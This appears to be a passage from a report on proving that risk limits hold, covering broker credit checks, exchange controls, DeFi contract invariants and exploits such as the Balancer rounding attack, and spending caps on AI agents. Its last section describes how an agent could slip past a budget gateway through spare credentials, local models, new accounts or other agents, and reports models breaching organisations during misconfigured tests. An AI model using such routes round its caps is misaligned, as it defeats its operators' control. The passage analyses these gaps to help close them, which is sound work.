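One repair is to make the check and the update indivisible, or atomic. Processors can do this with an instruction called compare-and-swap. Gateway A reads 9, then uses the instruction to change the total to 10 only if it is still 9. If Gateway B tries the same change a moment later, it fails, so Gateway B reads the total again, finds 10 and rejects its order. Each acceptance is again a single step, so the original proof applies. Blockchains that process transactions one at a time provide this automatically, which simplifies solvency rules in smart contracts. For a broker, however, every order must go through one counter, which adds delay if the gateways are in different buildings and stops trading if the counter fails.

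Another repair gives each gateway its own allowance, with the allowances adding up to no more than *L*. Each gateway can keep its total within its allowance without communicating with the others, and adding up these inequalities proves that the client's total stays within *L*. But the second property fails, because a gateway may reject an order that the client has room for. If both gateways have a $5 million allowance and have each used $4.5 million, neither can accept a $1 million order, even though the client has $1 million left.

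Gateways can transfer allowance between them as long as the sender reduces its allowance before the receiver increases its own. If the message between them is lost, part of the limit stays unused. The allowances would briefly add up to more than the limit if the receiver went first.

A broker can also leave the race in place and set the check's limit below the true one, but only if it knows the maximum number of uncounted orders. Cboe's futures exchange allows at most 64 unacknowledged messages between an order handler and a matching engine. Suppose a check counted only acknowledged orders and no order could exceed $100,000. When the check accepted an order, 63 others worth up to $6.3 million could be in transit. To enforce a $10 million limit, the check would have to stop accepting orders at $3.7 million.

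### A replacement that crosses a fill

A request to change an order also takes time to reach the venue, and the order may trade in the meantime. Suppose the client's $3 million of open orders is a single untraded order, and the client asks to raise it to $4 million. The broker computes 6 + 3 − 3 + 4 = 10 and approves the change. Before the request arrives, $2 million of the order trades, so *F* is 8 and *O* is 1.

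If the venue puts a new $4 million order in the book, the total is $12 million. If it treats $4 million as the size of the whole order, including the part that has already traded, it leaves $2 million open and the total is $10 million.

CME Group, which runs futures exchanges in Chicago and New York, offers both treatments. *iLink Order Cancel-Replace and In-Flight Mitigation* gives an example in which an order for 10 contracts has traded 2 when a request arrives to replace it with an order for 5. With in-flight mitigation, 3 contracts remain open. Without it, 5 remain open, and the customer may end up with 7 in total. Customers have to ask for the feature in the first replacement message for each order. A broker must therefore either assume in its proof that they do or reserve enough credit for the larger total.

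Cboe's futures exchange always applies the difference between the old and new order sizes, according to Cboe's *Order Cancel/Replace Request*. In the example above, the difference is $1 million, which Cboe would add to the $1 million still open. The total rises by the same amount whether the fill comes before or after the replacement, so $1 million is the right amount for a broker to reserve before sending the request.

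Reductions are more dangerous for the broker. Suppose the client instead asks to cut the $3 million order to $1 million, and the broker frees $2 million of credit as soon as it sends the request. Again, $2 million trades before Cboe processes the request. Cboe subtracts that $2 million from the requested $1 million, gets a negative number and cancels the rest of the order. The client has now traded $8 million, but the broker's total is $7 million until it learns of the fill. The broker could accept another $3 million of orders in the meantime, and the client could end up trading $11 million. The safe procedure is to reserve credit for an increase before sending the request, and to release credit for a reduction only after the venue confirms it. Credit for a cancelled order should also be held until the venue confirms, because a cancellation can arrive too late.

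CME had a milder version of this problem when it launched its Inline Credit Controls, which limit the number of contracts in an account. According to CME Group's *CME Account Manager* (2017), a replacement with in-flight mitigation could temporarily violate the account's limit and be rejected. The notice does not give the calculation, but the check may have added the replacement's full size to the contracts already traded. In the dollar example, that would give 8 + 4 = 12 and a rejection, although the true total would be 10. This error protects the limit but violates the second property. CME planned to remove it in a later phase.

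### Orders valued at the wrong price

The fill step of the proof assumes that the broker has reserved enough money to pay for the trade, which is true of a limit order to buy but not of a market order. Suppose the client with $1 million of room sends a market order for 10,000 shares. The last price the broker received was $100, so it reserves $1 million. The price has since risen to $103, so the order costs $1.03 million and the total becomes $10.03 million, which is over the $10 million limit.

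The broker can repair the proof by turning the market order into a limit order with a ceiling of, say, $105 and reserving $1.05 million, but the order would then no longer fit within the credit limit. For a sale, the limit price is a floor, so it does not cap the order's value. A client who offers 10,000 shares at $1 or better in a $100 market will sell about $1 million of stock, but a check that used the limit price would count only $10,000.

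Until July 2024, CME's main credit control, Globex Credit Controls (GC2), also valued orders at the wrong rate. GC2 lets a clearing firm, which guarantees other firms' trades, limit the margin those firms use. Margin is the deposit a trader must keep against possible losses. According to an earlier version of CME Group's *Globex Credit Controls*, GC2 calculated the maximum size of a firm's next order by dividing the firm's remaining credit by the average margin on the contracts it had traded that week. GC2 used this average whatever contract the order was for.

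In CME's example, the limit is $1,000,000. The firm has 10 stock index futures with a margin of $11,800 each and 10 ten-year Treasury futures with a margin of $2,125 each, so it has used $139,250 and has $860,750 left. Dividing the remaining amount by the average margin of about $6,963 gives a maximum of 124 contracts. GC2 would reject an order for 500 five-year Treasury futures, even though they need only $700,000 in margin, at $1,400 each. It would accept an order for 124 more index futures, which need $1,463,200. The firm's usage would then be $1,602,450, or 60% over its limit.

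The new method multiplies the order size by the margin for that contract and compares the result with the remaining credit. CME's example gives a new maximum of 615 five-year futures. But 615 contracts require $861,000 in margin, $250 more than the remaining credit, so the rule as stated would allow only 614. A programmer who copied the example's rounding instead of the rule would build a check that could let orders exceed the limit.

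### What the exchanges' controls count

Many exchanges offer such limits to their members and to the firms that guarantee those members' trades. NYSE lets firms set a credit limit on executed orders (*F* in the model), open orders (*O*), or both together (*F* + *O*). The property proved above is the combined limit.

GC2 counts open orders and trades, but trades in opposite directions offset each other. CME Group's *Globex Credit Controls* defines two measures.

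- Long usage = open buy orders + filled buy orders − filled sell orders
- Short usage = open sell orders + filled sell orders − filled buy orders

GC2 accepts an order if neither measure would exceed the limit. The induction still works because when a buy order trades, its value moves from open to filled, so long usage stays the same and short usage falls. When a sell order trades, short usage stays the same and long usage falls. The net position therefore stays within the limit in both directions, even if every open buy order trades and no sell order does.

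This guarantee is about net margin, and a clearing firm may want a different one. GC2 nets trades across a group of products, such as energy. A firm that buys crude oil futures and sells natural gas futures with the same total margin shows no net usage, but it could lose money on both.

Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, uses a similar formula but counts contracts. It checks its pre-trade limits in real time and rejects any order that would breach them, according to its presentation on trading safeguards (Eurex, 2026). Other controls act only after trades have happened. Equiduct's *Risk Management Specification* (2025) describes a daily limit on the value a participant trades on its European stock market. Eurex Clearing's *C7* (2024) describes a separate risk system that calculates margin across all the markets Eurex Clearing guarantees and reports any breach. The report then goes to the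 trading system.

| Control | What it counts | When it acts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME Group, GC2 | Margin on open orders and net trades | Before accepting an order | Rejects orders on the side that is over its limit |
| Eurex, pre-trade limits | Open and net traded contracts | Before accepting an order | Rejects the order |
| Equiduct, traded value limit | Value traded that day | After a breach | Cancels open orders and rejects new ones |
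| Eurex Clearing, risk protection | Margin and cash payments | After a reported breach | Notifies, slows or halts the member |

A check that counts only completed trades cannot guarantee that they stay within the limit. Suppose *L* is 10, *F* is 9 and *O* is 5. *F* is within the limit, but one large incoming order could trade with all the open orders and take *F* to 14, leaving no open orders to cancel.

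Cancelling open orders matters much less when the check has already counted them. In August 2023, CME removed a GC2 function that cancelled all open orders at 100% of the limit, according to CME Group's *Risk Management Tools User Manual* (2025). By contrast, under a US exchange's rule filing published by Justia (2020), the exchange cancels open orders after a breach and blocks new ones until the member or its clearing firm raises the limit.

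Eurex Clearing's middle response is to slow a member down, which roughly limits how much more it can trade. The clearing firm can make the member wait 250 milliseconds to 5 seconds between orders. If a halt followed ten seconds later, a member with a five-second gap could enter at most three more orders, although its older orders could still trade.

Even the pre-trade controls leave some orders out. CME Group's *CME Globex Credit Controls* states that GC2 checks mass quotes only after they trade. Market makers use mass quotes to update many prices at once. This is practical because they expect few of their quotes to trade, and counting them all could exhaust the limit. But when such a quote trades, *F* rises and *O* does not fall, so the limit can be exceeded. Eurex has also stopped counting options quotes towards its pre-trade limits. It offers market makers a separate protection that withdraws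 their quotes after too many trades, but only once the exchange has finished matching the incoming order.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof covers only orders that pass through the check. Knight had a position limit, but no automatic control on the path to the market used it. Exchanges can remove speed as a motive for avoiding a check. Under a rule filing published by Justia (2023), a firm could choose whether to set limits, but all orders would go through the same checks, so a firm without limits would gain no time. Limits also need care when trades can take separate routes. Eurex sets separate limits for its order book and for trades that members negotiate elsewhere, so a member with a limit of 100 contracts on each could buy 200 in total.

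GC2 resets filled positions to zero every evening, so a firm that buys up to its limit on five consecutive days and sells nothing will hold five times the limit, even though the property was true throughout each day.

Someone also has to enter the right limit. CME treats a missing limit in two opposite ways. In GC2, a newly created firm has a limit of zero and cannot trade until its clearing firm enters a figure. In the Inline Credit Controls, the default policy permits orders in a product with no limit set, subject to the firm's overall credit limit, according to CME Group's *Managing ICC Credit Controls / Product Limits*. A model in which *L* is always a number does not include this second case, so a proof about that model would not cover an account whose administrator forgot to enter a limit.

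Prices must be accurate as well. Equiduct converts trades to euros at the previous day's exchange rate. It normally checks order prices against the best current European quotes, then the last trade if there are no valid quotes, then the previous day's close. These fallbacks are safer than the −1 that Citigroup's system used for a missing price, but each is older than the one before. For options, GC2 uses a measure of price sensitivity that it updates once a day. In CME's example, the margin on one stock index option fell from $4,980 to $4,071 between one day's close and the next as the market rose. If the market had fallen instead, GC2 could have undercharged for the option until the evening.

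Finally, the check has to count fills correctly. CME Group's *Calculating ICC Limits* includes a crude oil example in which short usage is 104.5 + 20 − 25. CME gives the answer as 102.5, but the correct answer is 99.5. This is probably just a mistake in the documentation, and running the formula in a model would expose it.

Cancelled trades can let a member hold a position above its limit. When Eurex cancels a trade, it does not restore the part of the limit that the trade used. This is cautious for further trades in the same direction, but it may allow too many in the opposite direction. For example, a member with a limit of 100 contracts might sell 50 and then have the sale cancelled by Eurex. If the cancelled sale also stays in the formula for purchases, as Eurex's description suggests, the member's buy-side usage is −50. The member can then buy 150 contracts and hold all 150, even though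 every order passed the check.

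## Verified risk checks in on-chain lending and trading

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The program can hold digital currency, and anyone can send it instructions. In decentralised finance (DeFi), smart contracts make loans and run exchanges, so the program that applies a limit usually also holds the money.

Formal verification is more common in on-chain lending and trading than at conventional venues, where a formal specification brings the operator little revenue. One reason is that the code is public, so a verifier can work on the program that runs. The Certora Prover, made by the verification company Certora, translates a contract's compiled code into logic (Certora slides, 2024). Working from the compiled code removes much of the conformance problem that limited the model of UBS's dark pool.

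The programs are also small enough to verify, though verification can take a lot of work. Veridise's *Find out why MakerDAO chose us for crypto security* describes a review that focused on verifying operations of a single contract and took 14 person-months. Mistakes are hard to correct after launch. The core contracts of the second version of Balancer, an on-chain exchange, are immutable by design, so Balancer makes changes by deploying new pools and asking users to move. Because the contract holds the money, an attacker who finds a fault can often exploit it and take the money in a single transaction.

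### Collateral checks

An on-chain lender usually cannot sue a borrower or even identify one. According to *A theory of Lending Protocols in DeFi* (2025), this lack of enforcement distinguishes on-chain lenders from traditional ones. On-chain lenders rely on a collateral check, which tests whether the borrower's deposit is worth at least a set multiple of the loan.

Suppose a contract requires $150 of collateral for every $100 of debt. A borrower deposits $1,500 of ether, a cryptocurrency, and borrows $1,000. If ether falls by 10%, the deposit is worth $1,350 and the loan fails the check. Anyone may then repay part of the loan and take some of the collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation.

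A solvency invariant requires a contract's assets to cover what it owes after every transaction. The proof is by induction over the contract's functions, as it was for the credit limit. But in lending, a price change can break the invariant without any action by the borrower. Likewise, *A theory of Lending Protocols in DeFi* proves that every action except a price update preserves the total net worth of all users.

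Trail of Bits' *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) describes a fault that Certora found in the collateral check of the lender Compound. The contract used 16 yes-or-no markers to decide which assets to count, but a mask in the code read only the first eight. The contract ignored any collateral recorded in the other eight positions, so it could liquidate a borrower who had deposited more than enough. A tester who tried only a few kinds of collateral would never see the fault. To expose it, a verifier can check the property that the collateral the contract counts equals the collateral the user has deposited.

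### MakerDAO's accounting identity

MakerDAO manages DAI, a digital currency intended to stay worth one US dollar. Users create DAI by borrowing it against collateral held in accounts called vaults. In May 2022, DAI had a market value of about $6.5 billion, backed by about $10 billion of collateral, according to *When Invariants Aren't* by Kurt Barry, who worked on the protocol at MakerDAO, and Uri Kirstein, who worked at Certora.

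MakerDAO's engineers relied on an identity they called the Fundamental Equation of DAI, in which all the DAI in existence equals the debt of all vaults plus the "bad" debt that no vault owes.

The contract cannot update every vault each time interest accrues, so it stores the debt in two parts. For each type of collateral, it keeps a total of normalised debt, called *Art*, and an interest factor, called *rate*. The actual debt is *Art* × *rate*. If the fee is 5% a year, *rate* is 1.05² = 1.1025 after two years. A user who then borrows 110.25 DAI adds 100 to *Art*. In terms of what the contract stores, the identity becomes:

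total DAI = bad debt + the sum of *Art* × *rate* over all types of collateral

MakerDAO had used formal verification before it hired Certora. DappHub's *k-dss*, the original formal specification, defines when each contract function succeeds and when it fails, and its developers checked these claims against a formal definition of Ethereum's virtual machine. Barry and Kirstein describe this work as function-level. MakerDAO's *Formal Verification* lists function-level correctness separately from invariants of the whole system, and its list of completed work names components, such as the auctions, but not the properties proved. Engineers had known the identity since 2018 and believed it could be proved, but Barry and Kirstein do not report that anyone had proved it.

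While preparing the contracts for use on other blockchains, the MakerDAO team stated the identity as an invariant in the Certora Prover. The inductive proof failed for `init`, the function that activates a new collateral type by setting its *rate* to 1.

`init` runs only if *rate* is zero, which should mean that the collateral type is new. But `fold`, which adjusts *rate* as interest accrues, can lower it to zero after users have borrowed. Here is an example with 100 DAI of debt and no bad debt.

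| Step | *Art* | *rate* | Vault debt | Total DAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| `fold` lowers *rate* to 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `init` sets *rate* to 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

`fold` preserves the identity because it removes DAI to match the change in debt, and `init` sets *rate* to 1 if it is zero. Both functions work as intended, so a proof that each meets its own description can succeed even when the identity is false.

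The prover's counterexample contained only the last step. It began in a state where *rate* was zero and *Art* was not, and the prover does not check whether a contract can reach such a state. The engineers had to work out that `fold` could produce it. If the state had been unreachable, they could have repaired the proof by adding a second invariant, that *Art* is zero whenever *rate* is zero.

No money was at risk, because only MakerDAO's governance (the holders of its voting token) and contracts it trusts can call these two functions. Governance could already do worse damage, so the protocol delays governance actions to give users time to leave. MakerDAO planned to include a fix in future deployments on other blockchains.

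Even the new specification would not have proved the full identity, because it related the stored totals to one another without showing that each total was correct. For example, it did not show that the recorded amount of DAI equalled the sum of users' balances.

Trail of Bits, a security firm, later looked for the same violation with a fuzzer, a program that tries large numbers of random inputs, and found it in less than a minute on an ordinary computer. The firm sells this kind of testing and already knew which property to check, so the result does not show that a fuzzer would have found the fault unaided. But MakerDAO had also been using fuzzing. Apparently, the decisive step was to write down the identity and check it across sequences of calls, after which either tool could find the violation. Trail of Bits says that writing good invariants is 80% of the work.

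### Balancer's rounding fault

Attackers stole $121.1 million from Balancer on November 3, 2025, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, which reports on Balancer's post-mortem. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the loss at over $125 million, including losses at other projects that had copied the code. The $45.7 million in AMBCrypto's headline includes $19.3 million that was still in pools when Balancer paused them, so subtracting the full $45.7 million from the stolen amount would understate the loss.

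Traders on Balancer exchange tokens with a pool instead of with each other. A formula sets the price from the pool's token balances, and people who supply tokens receive shares in the pool. Blockchain programs generally calculate in whole numbers of a token's smallest unit, so they have to round.

The fault affected trades in which the user specifies the amount to receive and the pool calculates the payment. Some tokens are worth slightly more than the currency they represent, so the pool first multiplies the requested amount by an exchange rate. It rounded the result down, so it charged for slightly less than the user received. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, report a rate of about 1.058132 from the attack.

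| Amount requested, in smallest units | Exact result | Rounded result | Understated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17.988 | 17 | 5.5% |
| 50 | 52.907 | 52 | 1.7% |
| 17,000,000 | 17,988,250.95 | 17,988,250 | Less than 0.00001% |

In a normal trade, the error is far too small to be worth exploiting. The attackers made it large in three stages.

1. They exchanged pool shares for almost all of the pool's tokens, leaving less than about 100,000 of the smallest units. Balancer lets users settle a batch of trades at the end, so they could owe the shares without owning any.
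2. They repeated a cycle of three trades. The first prepared the balances, the second took tokens at too low a price, and the third restored the balances for the next cycle. The second trade was often for 17 units from a balance of 18.
3. The repeated losses lowered the value that the formula gave to a pool share. The attackers bought back the shares they owed at the reduced price and kept the difference.

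According to a comment in the code, the rounding should have minimal impact, and there would be no error unless a developer overrode the function that supplies the scaling factor. In 2021, Balancer's developers overrode that function for several new pools, including the type that attackers later drained. The change invalidated an assumption that had previously been true, as happened at Knight Capital when new code reused an old flag.

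### What the audits and proofs had covered

Balancer publishes a list of its audits and warns that they do not guarantee correctness. The entries most relevant to the attack are below, with comments drawn from the firms' own accounts: Brener and colleagues for OpenZeppelin, Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), and Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025).

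| Date | Firm | Scope | Relation to the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Vault and early pools | Preceded the new exchange rates |
| April 2021 | Trail of Bits | Vault and early pools | Preceded the fault, but found similar rounding problems |
| April 2021 | Certora | Vault | Did not cover the pools |
| October 2021 | Trail of Bits | Linear Pool, Stable Phantom Pool | Reported a rounding problem of "undetermined severity" |
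| October 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Stable Pool and a rewards contract | Did not cover the new pool types |
| September 2022 | Trail of Bits | Composable Stable Pool | Excluded the Stable Math library |
| September 2022 | Certora | Composable Stable Pool | Proved properties that did not restrict rounding |

The drained pools were mostly Composable Stable Pools, the later name for Stable Phantom Pools. Trail of Bits now says the attack used the same vulnerability it had reported in October 2021. At the time, its reviewers could not tell whether the rounding in the Linear Pools was exploitable, and they recommended extensive fuzzing of the direction of every rounding operation.

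Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) reports on three months of verification and manual review. The Composable Stable Pool contract was in scope, and the Certora Prover found bugs in the code. In its post-mortem, Certora names two properties that it proved:

- The users' share balances never add up to more than the recorded total of shares.
- Nobody can create new shares without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

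Neither property guarantees that a trade has a fair price. Suppose a pool has 100 shares and holds tokens worth $1,000. A trader takes tokens worth $10 and pays $9. Nobody has created any shares, and the same owners still hold all 100, so both properties hold. Each share is now worth $9.99 instead of $10. If the trader can repeat this cheaply enough, the pool's suppliers can lose nearly everything while both properties still hold.

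Certora has since identified two properties that it believes would have caught the fault. The first is that swapping a token for another and back never leaves the user with more than they started with. The second is that no user's action lowers the value of a share. The trade in the example immediately violates the second property.

### A fault of specification

Certora describes its 2022 properties as too weak to detect the fault, which implies that the proofs were sound but the specification was incomplete. In its report, Certora had claimed only that the code was "correct with respect to the formal rules" written by Balancer and Certora. Certora (2020) used almost the same words about Aave, an on-chain lender. The 2024 slides include a warning that users "need to prove the right properties".

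The defence is fair as far as the prover is concerned, because nothing suggests that either proved property was false. It is less reassuring to depositors, who want to know that nobody can take their money, because the proofs covered a narrower claim. Certora recognised the two missing properties only after the theft, although it says it routinely proves properties of this kind for lenders and exchanges. Trail of Bits recalls that in 2021 the industry did not consider rounding a significant risk. People tend to choose properties based on attacks they have seen or imagined, and attackers can look for others.

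The model may have been a problem as well as the specification. Certora replaced the Stable Math functions with abstractions to make the proofs manageable, and its post-mortem says this can hide small rounding losses that build up. If an abstraction calculated prices exactly, the round-trip property could hold in the model but fail in the contract. Someone who had thought of the right property in 2022 might therefore have proved it and still missed the fault.

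This difficulty arose in practice in Certora's later work on the third version of Balancer. The main contract was still too complex for a full proof of the round-trip property, so Certora proved it for simplified pools and added tests where calculations were too difficult for the prover. Certora acknowledges that the property does not exclude every exploit. Trail of Bits similarly says that the industry's usual rule, that rounding must favour the protocol, is not enough when one transaction combines several operations.

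Garg and Sarswat's uniqueness theorem for matching engines suggests a way to test whether a list of properties is complete. Balancer's two properties would fail this test, because two pools could satisfy both and charge different prices for the same swap. A complete specification would have to determine the payment, for example by requiring at least the exact mathematical amount and at most a few units more. Proving that the code meets it would be much harder because the pricing formula is nonlinear. Trail of Bits notes that nonlinear arithmetic is often difficult for provers, which may run out of time.

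### Do verified contracts lose less money?

Nobody seems to have measured this directly. The available studies count audits, which may not include formal proofs, and they disagree widely. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) analysed 218 incidents from January 2022 to March 2026, with losses of $7.76 billion. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) covered 135 incidents from the first half of 2026, with losses of $939.86 million. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on a verification tool, cites figures from the security firm Halborn.

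| Source | Share of incidents at audited projects | Share of losses at audited projects |
|---|---|---|
| Halborn, cited in *ESBMC* | 20% | 10.8% |
| Beyer | 48% | 55% |
| Gattermayer and colleagues | 50% | 77% |

The *ESBMC* survey treats Halborn's low figures as evidence of the "protective value" of formal verification before launch. The figures do not support that conclusion, even for audits, without data on what share of all projects had been audited. If 20% had been, attackers hit audited and unaudited projects at the same rate. If 60% had been, attackers hit audited projects at a sixth of the rate of unaudited ones.

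A few large thefts can also change the totals. Beyer's figures for 2025 imply that the audited losses include $1.44 billion taken from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit through phishing. Without that theft, audited projects' share of all losses falls from 55% to 45%. A proof about a smart contract would not have stopped the phishing, which deceived the people who approve payments.

Even a comparison with the right denominator would have selection bias. Teams that pay for proofs may be more careful in other ways, which would make verification look more effective than it is. Teams whose contracts hold more money have more reason to pay for proofs, but those contracts also attract more attackers, which would make verification look less effective. A list of thefts also omits faults that verifiers found before launch. A contract can be faulty even if no one has stolen from it. Beyer cites a study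 by Perez and Livshits in which attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of 23,327 contracts that analysis tools had flagged as vulnerable.

A useful study would compare annual losses per dollar held among contracts of similar size and age. It would also need to record which properties of each contract had been proved. Sorting contracts only into verified and unverified would count the Balancer theft as a failure of verification, even though it did not contradict a proved property.

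Gattermayer and colleagues identified 68 incidents at projects with a public audit and checked whether the part that failed had been within the scope of any of those audits. It was out of scope in 46 cases, in scope in 20, and unclear in 2. The out-of-scope incidents accounted for 94.4% of the losses in this group, or 72.1% without the two largest. The dataset includes no projects that escaped attack, so they do not claim to measure whether audits work. Two of them are affiliated with ack3, a firm that sells security reviews extending beyond the agreed code, so the emphasis on scope suits its business. Beyer, who also works for an audit firm, similarly found that about half of the losses in his data came from stolen keys, phishing, compromised dependencies and attacks on governance, which rarely appear in audit findings.

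### A collateral check with an attacker's prices

One of the two largest incidents of early 2026 involved a collateral check at Drift Protocol, a trading venue that lost $285 million. Attackers gained control of Drift's administrative keys, and then of its collateral settings and price sources. According to the dataset, the incident fell outside the scope of every audit that its compilers identified. The dataset does not record whether anyone had formally verified the check, so the incident is not a test of a proof. However, proofs of such checks often assume that the settings and prices are trustworthy, and in this case attackers controlled both.

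An attacker with these powers could create a worthless token, approve it as collateral and set its price at $1. If the contract requires $150 of collateral for every $100 of debt, a deposit of 150 million tokens supports a loan of $100 million. The lender loses the $100 million even though the check multiplies and compares correctly, and a theorem that no loan exceeds its permitted share of the collateral's recorded value remains true.

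A verifier could model the administrator as potentially malicious. The solvency invariant would then fail in two steps, a price change followed by a loan. To fix this, the developers would have to limit the administrator's powers, for example by delaying new collateral and manual price changes by two days. MakerDAO delays governance actions for a similar reason, and Trail of Bits recommends time delays and withdrawal rate limits as secondary controls. The delay is easy to state as a property and prove, but it would protect users only if someone noticed the pending change and either cancelled it or withdrew the money in time.

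## Spending and compute caps on AI systems as formal constraints

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next, such as calling another program or buying something. It can run up bills much as a faulty trading algorithm can. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. Their owners had set no budget and learned of the loop from a $47,000 bill.

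A cap on an AI system's spending is similar to the credit limit modelled earlier. Some researchers hope to prove much more about AI systems than that they stay within such a cap.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues set out the guaranteed safe AI framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts.

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
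- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification in the world model.

The first two correspond to the formal model and the property in the trading cases, but a world model usually has to cover much more. A model of a matching engine describes one program, whereas a world model for an AI system that runs a power grid has to include the weather, the power lines and the people who use electricity.

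Since nobody can predict outcomes exactly, the specification may be about probabilities. Ammann's May 2026 research plan, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of harm, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing.

The proof can be a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. One kind is a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state of the system. The number must be zero or less at the start and above zero in every forbidden state, and no permitted step may take it from zero or less to above zero. For the credit limit, *F* + *O* − *L* is such a function. It starts at −*L*, it is positive exactly when the client is over the limit, and the check prevents any step from making it positive. For a neural network that controls a machine, people may be unable to write a suitable function by hand. Ammann's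 plan is to have AI systems search for certificates, which a small, trusted program then checks.

### ARIA's change of plan

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. It runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. Its original aim was to show that AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that requires such guarantees.

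ARIA has since dropped two parts of this plan. In an interview (ARIA, 2025), the programme's director at the time said he had expected to choose none of the teams applying to develop its specialised machine learning, because general AI models would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into software tools for modelling and proof. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA also cancelled a planned call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million, and one of their aims is to contain AI agents.

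Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme is still accepting proposals, which ARIA reviews quarterly, and the current deadline is October 31, 2026. Neither the plan nor the programme page reports a finished proof about what an AI agent can spend.

Ammann expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce, but this would leave people with the harder job of checking the specifications and assumptions. She also notes that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question, which is the conformance problem again. As a further defence, she proposes monitoring whether observations of the real environment remain consistent with the model.

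### A cap on an agent and everything it delegates to

A resource cap *B* should cover the agent and everyone working for it. Let *D* be the set containing the agent's account, the accounts of any agents to which it delegates work, the accounts of their delegates, and so on. Let *u*ᵢ(*t*) be the amount that account *i* has used by time *t*. The property is:

Σ *u*ᵢ(*t*) ≤ *B* at every time *t*, where the sum runs over every account *i* in *D*

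The capped resource could be dollars, processor hours, or tokens, which are the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Providers usually charge by the token.

If every request passes through a gateway, the gateway can enforce a cap *B* in the same way as the credit check modelled earlier. Completed use *S* replaces filled trades, and the total maximum use *R* of requests in progress replaces open orders. The gateway accepts a request with maximum use *m* only if *S* + *R* + *m* ≤ *B*, and it reserves *m* in the same step. By the same induction, *S* + *R* never exceeds *B*.

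As Ye and Tan point out, the cost of a call to a language model is known only after the call ends, so the gateway needs a maximum cost. A limit on the length of the reply can provide one. Suppose a provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A call with 100,000 input tokens and at most 20,000 output tokens costs no more than $0.20 + $0.20 = $0.40. If the agent has $0.30 left, the gateway must refuse the call, even though a reply of 1,000 tokens would have brought the total to only $0.21.

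To avoid such refusals, an operator can let the gateway accept calls until the recorded total reaches the cap. But an agent with $0.30 left could then start 50 of these calls at once and exceed the cap by nearly $20.

A further rule for delegation requires that each agent's own use plus the allowances it gives to other agents not exceed its own allowance. The proof works upwards from agents with no delegates, which the gateway's rule keeps within their allowances. If each delegate and the agents below it together stay within the delegate's allowance, then the delegating agent and all the agents below it together stay within the delegating agent's allowance. At the top, this means that the whole group stays within *B*.

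Copying an agent's spending limit to its delegates, instead of dividing it among them, lets the group spend more than the original limit even if each agent obeys its own. If an agent with a $100 limit gives each of three delegates the same limit, the four agents can spend $400 in total. If each delegate then does the same, there are 13 agents and they can spend $1,300.

Agents can return what they don't use, but only after they have stopped and their last bill has arrived.

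### What the operator has to assume

The proof is about the gateway's totals, so it says something about real money or compute only if three assumptions hold.

The meter must record all use, at the right price and in the right unit. Suppose a request times out and the gateway releases the money reserved for it, but the provider finishes the work and charges for it. The gateway's total is now too low, and spending can exceed the cap even though the gateway followed its rule. The unit can also be a poor measure of the resource. A cap on tokens does not cap compute if the agent can use a few hundred tokens to start a week-long simulation on a rented server.

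Every route to the resource must pass through the gateway. Knight's order router traded without checking the position limit, and an agent could similarly bypass the gateway with a second password for the AI provider, a saved payment card or a model that it can run on its own machine. Even an AI developer can be wrong about what its test environment lets a model reach. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

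The gateway must also be able to identify which accounts belong to *D*. An agent might open a new account. The operator can prevent this by letting only the gateway open accounts, but this again assumes that the agent has no other route. An agent might also persuade another company's agent to do some work for it. Whoever writes the specification must decide whether that work should count towards the cap, and there is no obvious answer.

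The proof that a cap holds treats the AI agent as a source of requests and covers every possible sequence of them, including one chosen by an attacker, so it needs no assumptions about the AI model. This makes a cap much easier to verify than the model's behaviour, which depends on billions of learned numbers.

Researchers have made a start on the harder problem with very small examples. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an automated method that analyses a neural network trained to add numbers and writes Python code for the algorithm it learned. The researchers then proved that this algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The proof covers the extracted algorithm, so to get a guarantee, a user would have to run that code instead of the network or prove that the two always agree. Running the code is clearly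 better for addition, but it is much less clear that anyone could extract a readable program from a large language model.

A cap also does not restrict how the agent uses the resource. An agent with a $500 budget can waste all of it, or spend ten cents on a message that does great harm, without violating the cap.

### Amazon's policies for tool calls

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gateway of roughly this kind, called AgentCore Gateway. It sits between an agent and its tools, the programs the agent can call, for example to refund a customer. The feature that applies the operator's rules to these calls became generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

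The operator writes the rules in Cedar, a policy language that AWS developed. The gateway refuses every call unless a `permit` rule allows it, and a `forbid` rule overrides any `permit`. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises treating the language model as an untrusted actor, which is why the checks are outside the agent.

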